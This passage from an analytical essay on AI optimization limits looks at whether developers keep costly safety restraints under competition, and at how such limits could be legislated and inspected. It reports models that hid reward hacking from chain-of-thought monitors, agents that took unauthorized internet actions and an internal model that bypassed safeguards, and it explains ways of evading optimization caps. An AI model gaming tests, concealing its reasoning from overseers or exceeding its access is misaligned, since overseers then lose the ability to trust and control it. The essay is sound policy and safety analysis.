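No leading AI developer has said that it uses a quantilizer, and several research teams have loosened or dropped the KL penalty. The closest evidence is how developers have treated other restraints that lowered performance or caused delays. Most of these limit the pace of development rather than how hard a system optimizes, but we can see from them how much developers have been willing to give up and whether their rivals gave up the same.

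### The rule against grading written reasoning

The restraint closest to an optimization limit is to reward a reasoning model only for its final answer and not score its chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before answering. Many safety researchers want developers to do this even where scoring the CoT would help. The restraint limits what training optimizes, but not how strongly it does so.

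People can read a model's written reasoning and catch misbehaviour in it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models exploiting a flaw in their training often write that they are about to do so, sometimes as plainly as "Let's hack". Training that rewards only the answer puts little pressure on the model to omit such remarks. If a developer also scores the reasoning, it becomes a proxy for good behaviour, and a model can raise its score by leaving out evidence of misbehaviour.

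In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that was learning to write programs and sometimes cheated on the tests. They added a penalty for written reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour, but more of it taught the model to cheat without mentioning it. This is the usual pattern of over-optimization, except that the developer also loses the means of noticing the cheating. Baker and colleagues suggested that developers might have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up the early improvement to keep the written reasoning honest.

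The paper by Korbak and colleagues has authors from the rival companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, who backed the idea only as individuals. They recommend that developers measure how well people can monitor the working, publish the results and take them into account when training and releasing models. If the working becomes harder to monitor during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model, which is a form of early stopping. Korbak and colleagues don't ask for a ban, and they would let a developer score the working if that greatly improved the model's behaviour and made monitoring only slightly harder.

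Nobody has published a good estimate of how much a leading developer would lose by following the rule. Korbak and colleagues mention one possible loss, since scoring each step could help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. The loss from giving up rewards for shorter working is easier to estimate. Korbak and colleagues list these rewards among the kinds of training that might make the working less honest, and in the experiments described earlier, such rewards shortened answers by about a quarter with little loss of accuracy. A developer that gave them up would produce about a third more text for the same answers. A looser version of the rule, which forbids only scoring what the working says, would avoid this loss.

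### Breaches at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have broken the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents at Anthropic. In the largest, a technical error let the reward depend on the model's chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples. Anthropic seems not to have clearly decided whether to follow the rule for Claude Opus 4.

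Avoiding the largest breach would have been cheap. Redwood Research, a safety research organization, estimates that someone could have noticed the error in a few hours, and that a process to catch most such errors would have taken a couple of weeks of one person's time. It suggests inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward system receives. If 8% of them contain the working, the chance that all 100 are clean is

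$$0.92^{100} \approx 0.02\%.$$

The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error.

These breaches are therefore poor evidence that competition makes limits too great a disadvantage to keep. Anthropic did not rely much on the model's written reasoning in its risk assessments, so protecting it was not a high priority. Redwood Research guesses that nobody was responsible for checking every training task. A company in a hurry is more likely to leave such a gap. But the objection predicts that a developer would choose to score the reasoning to get a better model, and Anthropic did not do that.

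Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping to the rule. OpenAI then built an automatic scanner, searched its past training runs and found that it had broken the rule too. Graders had seen the working in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts during training. Several smaller or faster models were also affected, but GPT-5.5 was not. OpenAI found no clear sign that the working had become less honest, and it kept its policy.

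Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepts OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about the accidental grading. He puts the chance that the models learned to stop mentioning worrying things, such as a goal of gaining power, at perhaps 3%. If a model mentioned such a goal in 0.1% of the graded attempts and was penalized only then, the penalties would affect 15 in every million attempts overall. That is too few to show up in OpenAI's tests, but the training run was so large that they might still have taught the model not to mention the goal.

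The rule has lasted as a policy at OpenAI, and both companies disclosed their breaches. Training can also affect a model's written reasoning without breaking the rule. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't clearly separate the written reasoning from the answer. In his view, training that rewards a presentable answer therefore makes the written reasoning more presentable too. He doesn't think the accidental breaches are the main cause of the difference.

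### Astra's unwritten reasoning

OpenAI's Astra model is a clearer case of a developer weakening a safeguard to gain performance. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had improved the model with a new technique that would leave less of its thinking visible. The technique, called recurrent depth, passes information through some of the model's layers more than once before the model produces any text.

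In an ordinary language model, each layer does one step of a calculation, so a calculation with more steps than the model has layers has to pass through its written reasoning. If a problem takes 1,000 steps in a row and a model can do 100 before it writes, it has to write something down at least nine times. If it can do 200, it has to write at least four times, so people have fewer notes to read.

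The commercial reason was efficiency, since a looped model needs less computing power for each request and businesses were complaining about the price of the best models, according to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be breaking "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry." Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people could not read any of a model's reasoning.

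Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning readable. His main evidence, reported in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), is that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little without writing its reasoning down, so on that measure Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Doubling the depth once is a small loss, but if each new model doubled it again, the fifth could do 32 times as much before writing anything.

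Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to consider whether to go ahead with a design that made models harder to monitor, and to document the decision if they did. OpenAI has at least published a bad result in Astra's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. A passage quoted in the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor* acknowledges that Astra's working contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

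It isn't clear how much of that decline comes from the new design. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for other reasons, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports him. The study measured how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Models that are better at predicting text, and models with some changes of design, do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give models more control over what they write. The researchers call these measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

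If that is right, every developer could keep the rule against grading the working and still lose most of what the rule protects. Competition would be an indirect cause, because the same improvements that win customers also make the working less informative. But developers have their own reasons to keep the working readable. Investigators relied heavily on it to find out how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI says it is investing in monitoring it as agents run. A company that can't tell what its agents are doing may soon be responsible for another attack, so unreadable working harms OpenAI too.

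### Frameworks that depend on rivals

Large developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will put in place before training or releasing dangerous models. In two of these frameworks, developers plan for the situation described in the objection.

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Its stated reason was that a rival's unsafe system would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve less.

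The clause makes a promise to keep safeguards conditional on rivals keeping theirs. That might be stable if every developer had the same clause, because none could use it until another had weakened its safeguards. But a single developer without such a promise can release the others, and OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions in its own clause are met. The clause lets a company lower its safeguards most of the way to the level of its least careful rival.

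In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its unilateral promise, made in the original 2023 version, to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' capabilities. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

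Anthropic's other reasons were that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company could hardly provide some of the strongest safeguards on its own. Even so, this is the closest match in the public record to the objection, because a developer withdrew a costly promise and named its competitors as a reason.

A promise to pause requires no sacrifice until the company reaches the point where it has to stop. Anthropic kept its promise while that point was distant, then dropped it as its models became more dangerous and keeping the promise would have meant giving up more. The same could happen to a promised limit on optimization. A company would probably find the limit easy to keep until it had a model that would sell much better without it.

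According to *TIME*, Anthropic would still delay development under the revised policy if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This resembles the third reply to the objection, in which a developer uses its lead to be more careful. It also shows the weakness of that reply, since two nearly level companies can each conclude that neither is leading.

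### Four endorsements in nine hours

By early September 2026, Anthropic had joined OpenAI in temporarily halting some reinforcement learning because agents in test environments had taken unauthorized action on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Pausing training doesn't make the model optimize less hard once training resumes. Both companies were also reacting to trouble with their own agents, so their halts provide little evidence about whether a company would copy a restraint before anything had gone wrong.

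On 12 September, the heads of four leading developers endorsed a slower pace, all within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the sequence in US Eastern time.

| Time | Who | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Published his essay calling for a slower pace |
| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Wrote "Dario is right" |
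| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed that developers need to pace the frontier |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct but said the details needed work |

Musk's support was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of earlier calls by the industry to slow down. But agreeing in public is easy, and the three who replied to Amodei did not say in those posts how much slower they would go or when they would start. David Sacks, a former Trump official who opposes slowing down, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to do it without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know they had only been trying to shape regulation in their own favour.

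Martin thinks the companies see their position as a prisoner's dilemma. A public endorsement does little to get them out of it, because a company that intends to keep racing can make one too. He adds that shares in AI companies fell that week. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded at the time, so most of the immediate loss fell on investors in other companies, but it showed both firms how investors might react if they slowed down.

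Altman did announce one costly decision. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, joined the stock market on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest offering on record. Delaying a share sale may protect later restraints on models, since a private company has fewer shareholders who might object to them, but the delay itself doesn't restrain any model.

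Some of what Amodei promised in his September essay has happened. He wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The expensive part of his plan was going slower. Anthropic took its first large unilateral step toward that eleven weeks after the essay.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

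On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text before any reinforcement learning. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, which makes it a better test of voluntary restraint than the halts in September. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

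Under the third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment and a small first step towards preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human guidance.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how much these measures would slow AI down. In their model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the delay, though they think the true figure is slightly higher. The main reason is probably that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. When the training run starts, the company can use what its researchers have learned and make up most of the lost time.

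The waiting period sounds shorter but could matter more, because it applies to every new frontier model and interrupts the use of each one to speed up work on the next.

| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |

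The estimates for the wait assume that it stays in force the whole time AI is taking over AI research, but Anthropic has promised only to try it. If the delay reduced Anthropic's lead over a rival by its full length, a two-month lead would have shrunk by about a quarter at the first of those two milestones and by about half at the second. Anthropic would therefore be more tempted to end the experiment as research became more automated, which is also when the wait would do the most good.

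We can't learn much about costly restraints from a delay of two or three days, because rivals have little reason to exploit it and Anthropic gives up little by keeping it. The pause on releases may well cost more money, since customers who want a newer model can buy one elsewhere. But the company can go on using unreleased models itself once the 14 days are over, so the pause needn't slow its research at all and may do little to slow the race.

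OpenAI did not announce a matching delay that day. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, published their own essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and gained access to the internet. Each company has therefore held back some training, but at different times and for different reasons. Lotz notes that both acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

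Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead to act in line with its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is only partly persuaded. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but at other times doesn't, and that circumstances have sometimes left it little choice. Anthropic's delay lasts until January at the earliest, and Amodei has not made it conditional on what a rival does. If the safety work takes longer than six weeks, the company will have to decide whether to extend the delay while competitors continue training.

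## Whether a limit can be written into rules and checked

A law that bound every developer would spare Anthropic that decision, because its competitors would have to wait too. But a law limiting optimization has to describe the limit in words a court can apply and an inspector can check. This is difficult for the limits researchers have designed, and neither the laws in force in Europe and California nor the leading proposals mention any of them.

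### A number in a settings file

The obvious rule would set a minimum parameter value, such as a *q* of at least 0.1 for quantilizers or a lowest permitted β for KL penalties. Outsiders can't see these parameters, and an engineer can change them in seconds. The minimum also means little unless the rule specifies the base distribution. Suppose a developer starts with a base distribution of human actions, keeps only the top 1% by proxy score, and uses the result as its new base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer drawing from the new distribution complies with the rule but behaves exactly like a 0.001-quantilizer drawing from the old one.

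A developer can get round a minimum β in a similar way, by resetting the reference model from time to time. It can also scale up the reward, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

Legislators could instead cap the divergence, measured from a reference model the developer has deposited with a regulator. The developer would then gain nothing by rescaling the reward. But the divergence is an average over prompts, so someone has to choose the prompts, and a low average doesn't rule out a rare disaster. In the earlier example, a system made one action a million times as likely with a divergence of only 0.013 nats.

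The right cap also varies between products. Aouad and colleagues found that the best KL budget grows with the amount of human feedback used to train the reward model. A single legal cap would be too strict for a developer with plenty of good data and too loose for one with little.

### Caps on computing power

Regulators can count computing power, or compute, much more easily. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, one step of arithmetic, and large training runs take more than 10²⁴ of them. The most detailed plan for a cap is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The table compares the treaty's thresholds with those in force in Europe and California.

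| Rule | Operations | What happens above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer has to publish safety information and report incidents |
| Draft treaty, any training | 10²² | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the training |
| Draft treaty, further training of an existing model | 10²³ | Banned |
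| Draft treaty, new models | 10²⁴ | Banned |

The European and Californian thresholds determine which developers have duties, and a developer may go as far above them as it likes. Only the treaty sets a maximum. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also set one.

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimizes a system's parameters, including reinforcement learning. They would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use compute as "an available proxy". Developers under their proposed treaty would have a strong incentive to get as much as possible out of the compute they are allowed.

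A developer can get around a cap on training compute by improving its algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a developer that stayed at the cap could train a model that would once have needed 27 times as much compute. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower the cap to compensate. But if the agency divided a cap of 10²⁴ operations by three every year, it would reach about 1.2 × 10²² after four years. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform that many operations in nine days. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research into better training methods as well.

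A developer can also move its optimization to after training. Picking the best of 1,000 answers from a finished model can make an answer up to 1,000 times as likely, the same factor as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001. This changes no parameters, and the treaty's training cap doesn't cover it. This gap is one reason *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes a different basis for regulating agents. An inspector could count the steps an agent takes on its own, but that would measure its autonomy, not how hard it optimizes.

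A cap on reinforcement learning alone would come closer to limiting optimization, because that is the stage where developers train a language model to earn a higher score. The nearest existing proposal is the treaty's limit of 10²³ operations on further training, which is far too loose. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to write a word fragment and six more to train on it. A model with 70 billion parameters could therefore train on about 36 million answers of 5,000 fragments each before reaching the limit. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues described earlier, gains stopped carrying over after about 150,000 samples.

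Tightening the cap would help, but a developer could respond by weakening the KL penalty so that each training step moved the model further. The developer could also have one model write many answers, then select the best and use them as ordinary training text for the next model.

Experts have disagreed about whether to count this later training. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only the large first run, partly because it fits the known relationship between compute and ability. President Biden's 2023 order on AI left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that the question has become more important because the same compute produces different gains in different kinds of training, most clearly in the training that teaches models to reason. California's law counts fine-tuning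 and reinforcement learning but adds their compute to that of the first run, so a developer below the threshold can shift compute between the first run and later training without changing its legal position.

### Bans on a class of system

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. If such an agent is meant to maximize a reward that people can withhold, it has a strong incentive to stop them from withholding it. The paper's co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

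Cohen discussed the definition of a long-term planning agent on a podcast from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time. This definition describes how a system chooses, so it comes closer to describing optimization than any compute threshold does.

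A maximizer with a distant goal clearly fits. A quantilizer probably fits too, because it also ranks plans by how well they serve a goal. Cohen would exempt systems that are basically pure imitations of people, which is what a quantilizer becomes at *q* = 1. The law would have to set the lowest *q* that still qualifies for the exemption. If it regulated every quantilizer with *q* below 1, developers would gain no legal advantage from keeping a limit. If it exempted all quantilizers, developers could get a near-maximizer exempted by describing it as a quantilizer with a tiny *q*.

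Inspectors would also struggle to classify today's chatbots. Cohen says they are technically reinforcement learners, but not very strong ones, since most of their ability comes from imitating human text. He therefore suggests that regulators list dangerous capabilities and estimate the resources and training that would produce them. Compute could be one rough indicator, so his ban would share some weaknesses of compute caps. Cohen and colleagues also want mandatory reporting and controls on production.

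A developer might comply by shortening the system's horizon. Cohen designed an agent that optimizes only for reward within a single episode, during which it is sealed in a room with a person. A less careful developer could run thousands of short episodes and pass notes from each to the next, so that the episodes together pursued a distant goal even though no single one did. Inspectors would have to examine the whole setup as well as the model.

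A bill in Congress from Sanders and Casar would ban AI systems based on what they can do. According to a summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and also any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

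Under this definition, an optimization limit would not exempt a general system from the ban. The bill covers systems that someone can "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level, and changing *q* or a search setting is among the easiest modifications. The bill would not ban a narrow system that maximized a bad proxy, such as one that wrote misleading advertisements.

The full text of Sanders' bill was not yet public when he announced it, and it was unclear how much support it had, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Federal AI legislation was still largely stalled on 30 November, Stanton reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). That may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though the White House may resist.

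### Duties in Europe and California

Laws now in force mostly require developers to assess and report risks, and leave them to decide how hard their systems optimize. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document their main design choices in training, including what the model is designed to optimize for. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office can therefore find out which proxy a developer chose, but the Act doesn't limit how hard the developer may optimize for it.

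Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks, test the models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to the European Commission. A code of practice offers one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who follow the code must always consider four risks, including loss of control. They must keep assessing and reducing risks until every risk is acceptable, and they must examine a model's propensities as well as its abilities. A tendency to game tests could count as a propensity, so this requirement is the closest European rules come to addressing over-optimization.

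The Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and recall them began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Which developers face the strictest duties depends partly on the compute threshold. In a statement published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who drafted the code's safety chapter said they had assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold might soon stop distinguishing the most advanced models.

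California's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Every developer above the compute threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

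The legal duty to follow one's own framework could make a voluntary limit enforceable. If a large developer wrote in its framework that it would keep every model within a certain divergence of a fixed reference, breaking that promise would violate the law. The developer could still withdraw the promise, as Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Even a promise that can be publicly withdrawn is more than most developers now offer, but it would not bind a rival that never made it.

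SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. This definition would not cover flattery that slightly damages many friendships.

Duties about outcomes have an advantage here because nobody has to specify the limit. A developer can choose whichever safeguard reduces the risk at the lowest cost, and a good optimization limit might be it. But regulators learn about outcomes through tests and incident reports, which are proxies for safety. A developer can train a model to pass the tests while still optimizing as hard as before. Cohen adds that a sufficiently advanced agent may recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. Years of good results on weaker agents would then be little evidence of how that agent will behave.

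### A waiting period set by law

Amodei's proposed law would combine several of these approaches. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and it would let the government block a model's release or its internal training and use. Its new element is a legal version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests barring developers from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

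Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait Amodei wants for everyone, as one would expect if competition puts a company that holds back alone at a disadvantage. Rivals would also lose something by waiting. Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models only a day before the essay appeared, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

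Lifland's group estimates that the longer wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five. They generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, which leaves room for evasion. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that two distinct models may differ only by a little fine-tuning. If an improvement counts as significant at 10%, a developer could make six updates of 5% each and end up with a model 34% better than the original without triggering the rule. Regulators could close this gap by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait.

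A wait is easier to enforce than a minimum β because an inspector could learn from company logs when training ended and which models worked on which research projects. A wait doesn't limit how hard a model optimizes, either during the wait or after it, but it gives people time to examine the model before it helps build a successor. That time matters if Demski and Garrabrant are right that a limited system has no special reason to limit the systems it builds.

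Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but expects arguments over individual cases because the science of risk assessment is still immature. He would prefer to cap the compute that companies may use for AI research.

### What inspectors could check

A compute cap could be enforced fairly well by monitoring chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with about 10,000 advanced chips. They are unsure about centres with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Their proposed treaty would require owners to put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors could use cameras, power readings and measurements of network traffic. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training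 while still allowing finished models to run.

None of this equipment would detect an optimization limit. A training run with a strict KL penalty can use the same chips for nearly the same time as a run without one. The run with the penalty may even look slightly larger, because the developer also has to run the reference model.

Inspectors could check a limit that operates while a system is in use by rerunning some of the system's work on a frozen copy of the model and its software, deposited by the developer. With the same inputs and random numbers, the copy should reproduce each output exactly, so a mismatch would reveal that someone had changed *q*. The inspectors would have to supply the random numbers, because otherwise the developer could run a 0.1-quantilizer 100 times and report only the best result, which would be about as good as a draw at *q* = 0.001.

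Random checks work best against routine cheating. If inspectors rerun 300 randomly chosen tasks, they have a 95% chance of catching a developer that drops the limit on 1% of its tasks, but only a 0.3% chance if it drops the limit on one task in 100,000. A developer with a few extremely valuable decisions could cheat on just those, so inspectors would need to check the most important tasks every time.

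Checking a limit that operates during training requires access to the training itself. Embedded evaluators could help most here, because Amodei wants them to examine training pipelines and processes as well as finished models. An evaluator with an employee's access could read β in the code and check whether anyone had changed the reference model.

Scher and colleagues would go further by requiring the developer to hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute before a monitored run began. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only methods on an approved list. The list is meant to keep out new algorithms, but it could also allow reinforcement learning only with a KL penalty against a fixed reference model. This scheme could enforce such a condition more easily than the others described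 here.

Government inspectors, which other industries already use, are one answer to Karpf's worry about who pays the evaluators. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors in each commercial nuclear plant, and that American slaughterhouses can't operate unless federal inspectors are present. Government salaries would remove evaluators' direct dependence on AI companies, but evaluators might still be tempted to join one later.

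Employees can also provide information. SB 53 lets them report confidentially, and from 2027 the state's attorney general must publish an anonymized summary of their reports each year. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do frontier research, few enough for governments to interview many of them. A company that secretly removed a limit would have to trust every engineer who could see the code not to report it. But employees can report only what they notice. When Anthropic accidentally let its graders see models' written reasoning, nobody seems to have noticed the largest error for some time.

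### Lessons from arms control

Access this deep creates a problem that has caused many attempts at arms control to fail. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. When no inspection can meet both conditions, states keep arming even though they would all save money by stopping.

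Checking an optimization limit exposes more sensitive information than checking a compute cap. Counting chips reveals how much computing power a developer has, which its rivals can often estimate anyway. Checking a KL penalty, however, means reading the training code and examining the reward model, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A Chinese inspector who did this in an American laboratory could learn enough to close part of the American lead.

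Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. They would bar inspectors from taking data out of the building, but inspectors can remember what they read. A leak would matter less under their treaty than under a narrower one, because their treaty would also ban the research and large training runs in which a rival could use the secrets.

States have often limited only the activities they could observe. The 1963 test ban treaty didn't cover underground nuclear tests, because they were hard to detect. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, so each could check how the other's missiles performed. This is an encouraging precedent for checking how a system performs, but a missile test is a discrete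 event that the other side can usually see.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the performance of warships by limiting their tonnage, which could be measured. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited new battleships to 35,000 tons each and set a total tonnage for each navy. The treaty named the ships to be scrapped, and the parties agreed to notify each other when they replaced a ship. The battleship limits largely held for more than a decade, partly because battleships take years to build and are very hard to hide.

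The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted cruisers less than battleships. It allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons and didn't limit their number, so competition moved to large cruisers until another treaty restricted those as well in 1930. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers also exceeded 10,000 tons, and foreign observers, who could count the ships, had no way to weigh them. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

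A compute cap could have a similar history. It would probably hold for the largest training runs, which are hard to hide, as battleships were. Developers would then compete through better algorithms and more search after training, and they might understate whatever inspectors couldn't measure. A cap that lasted a decade would still be valuable to anyone who thinks safety research needs that long.

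### The United States and China

A national law can bind rival companies in one country, but not a foreign state. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

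In September 2026 the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small step by the two governments. Amodei welcomed the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation, but urged the United States to keep its export controls. A hotline can help keep an accident from becoming a conflict, but it doesn't require either side to change how it builds AI systems.

An agreement between two governments to limit optimization would have to do more than require an officer to approve a military system's plans, since the system could still search millions of plans for the highest-scoring one. To limit the search itself, the governments would have to let each other's inspectors examine their weapons' software. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is most severe for this kind of inspection.
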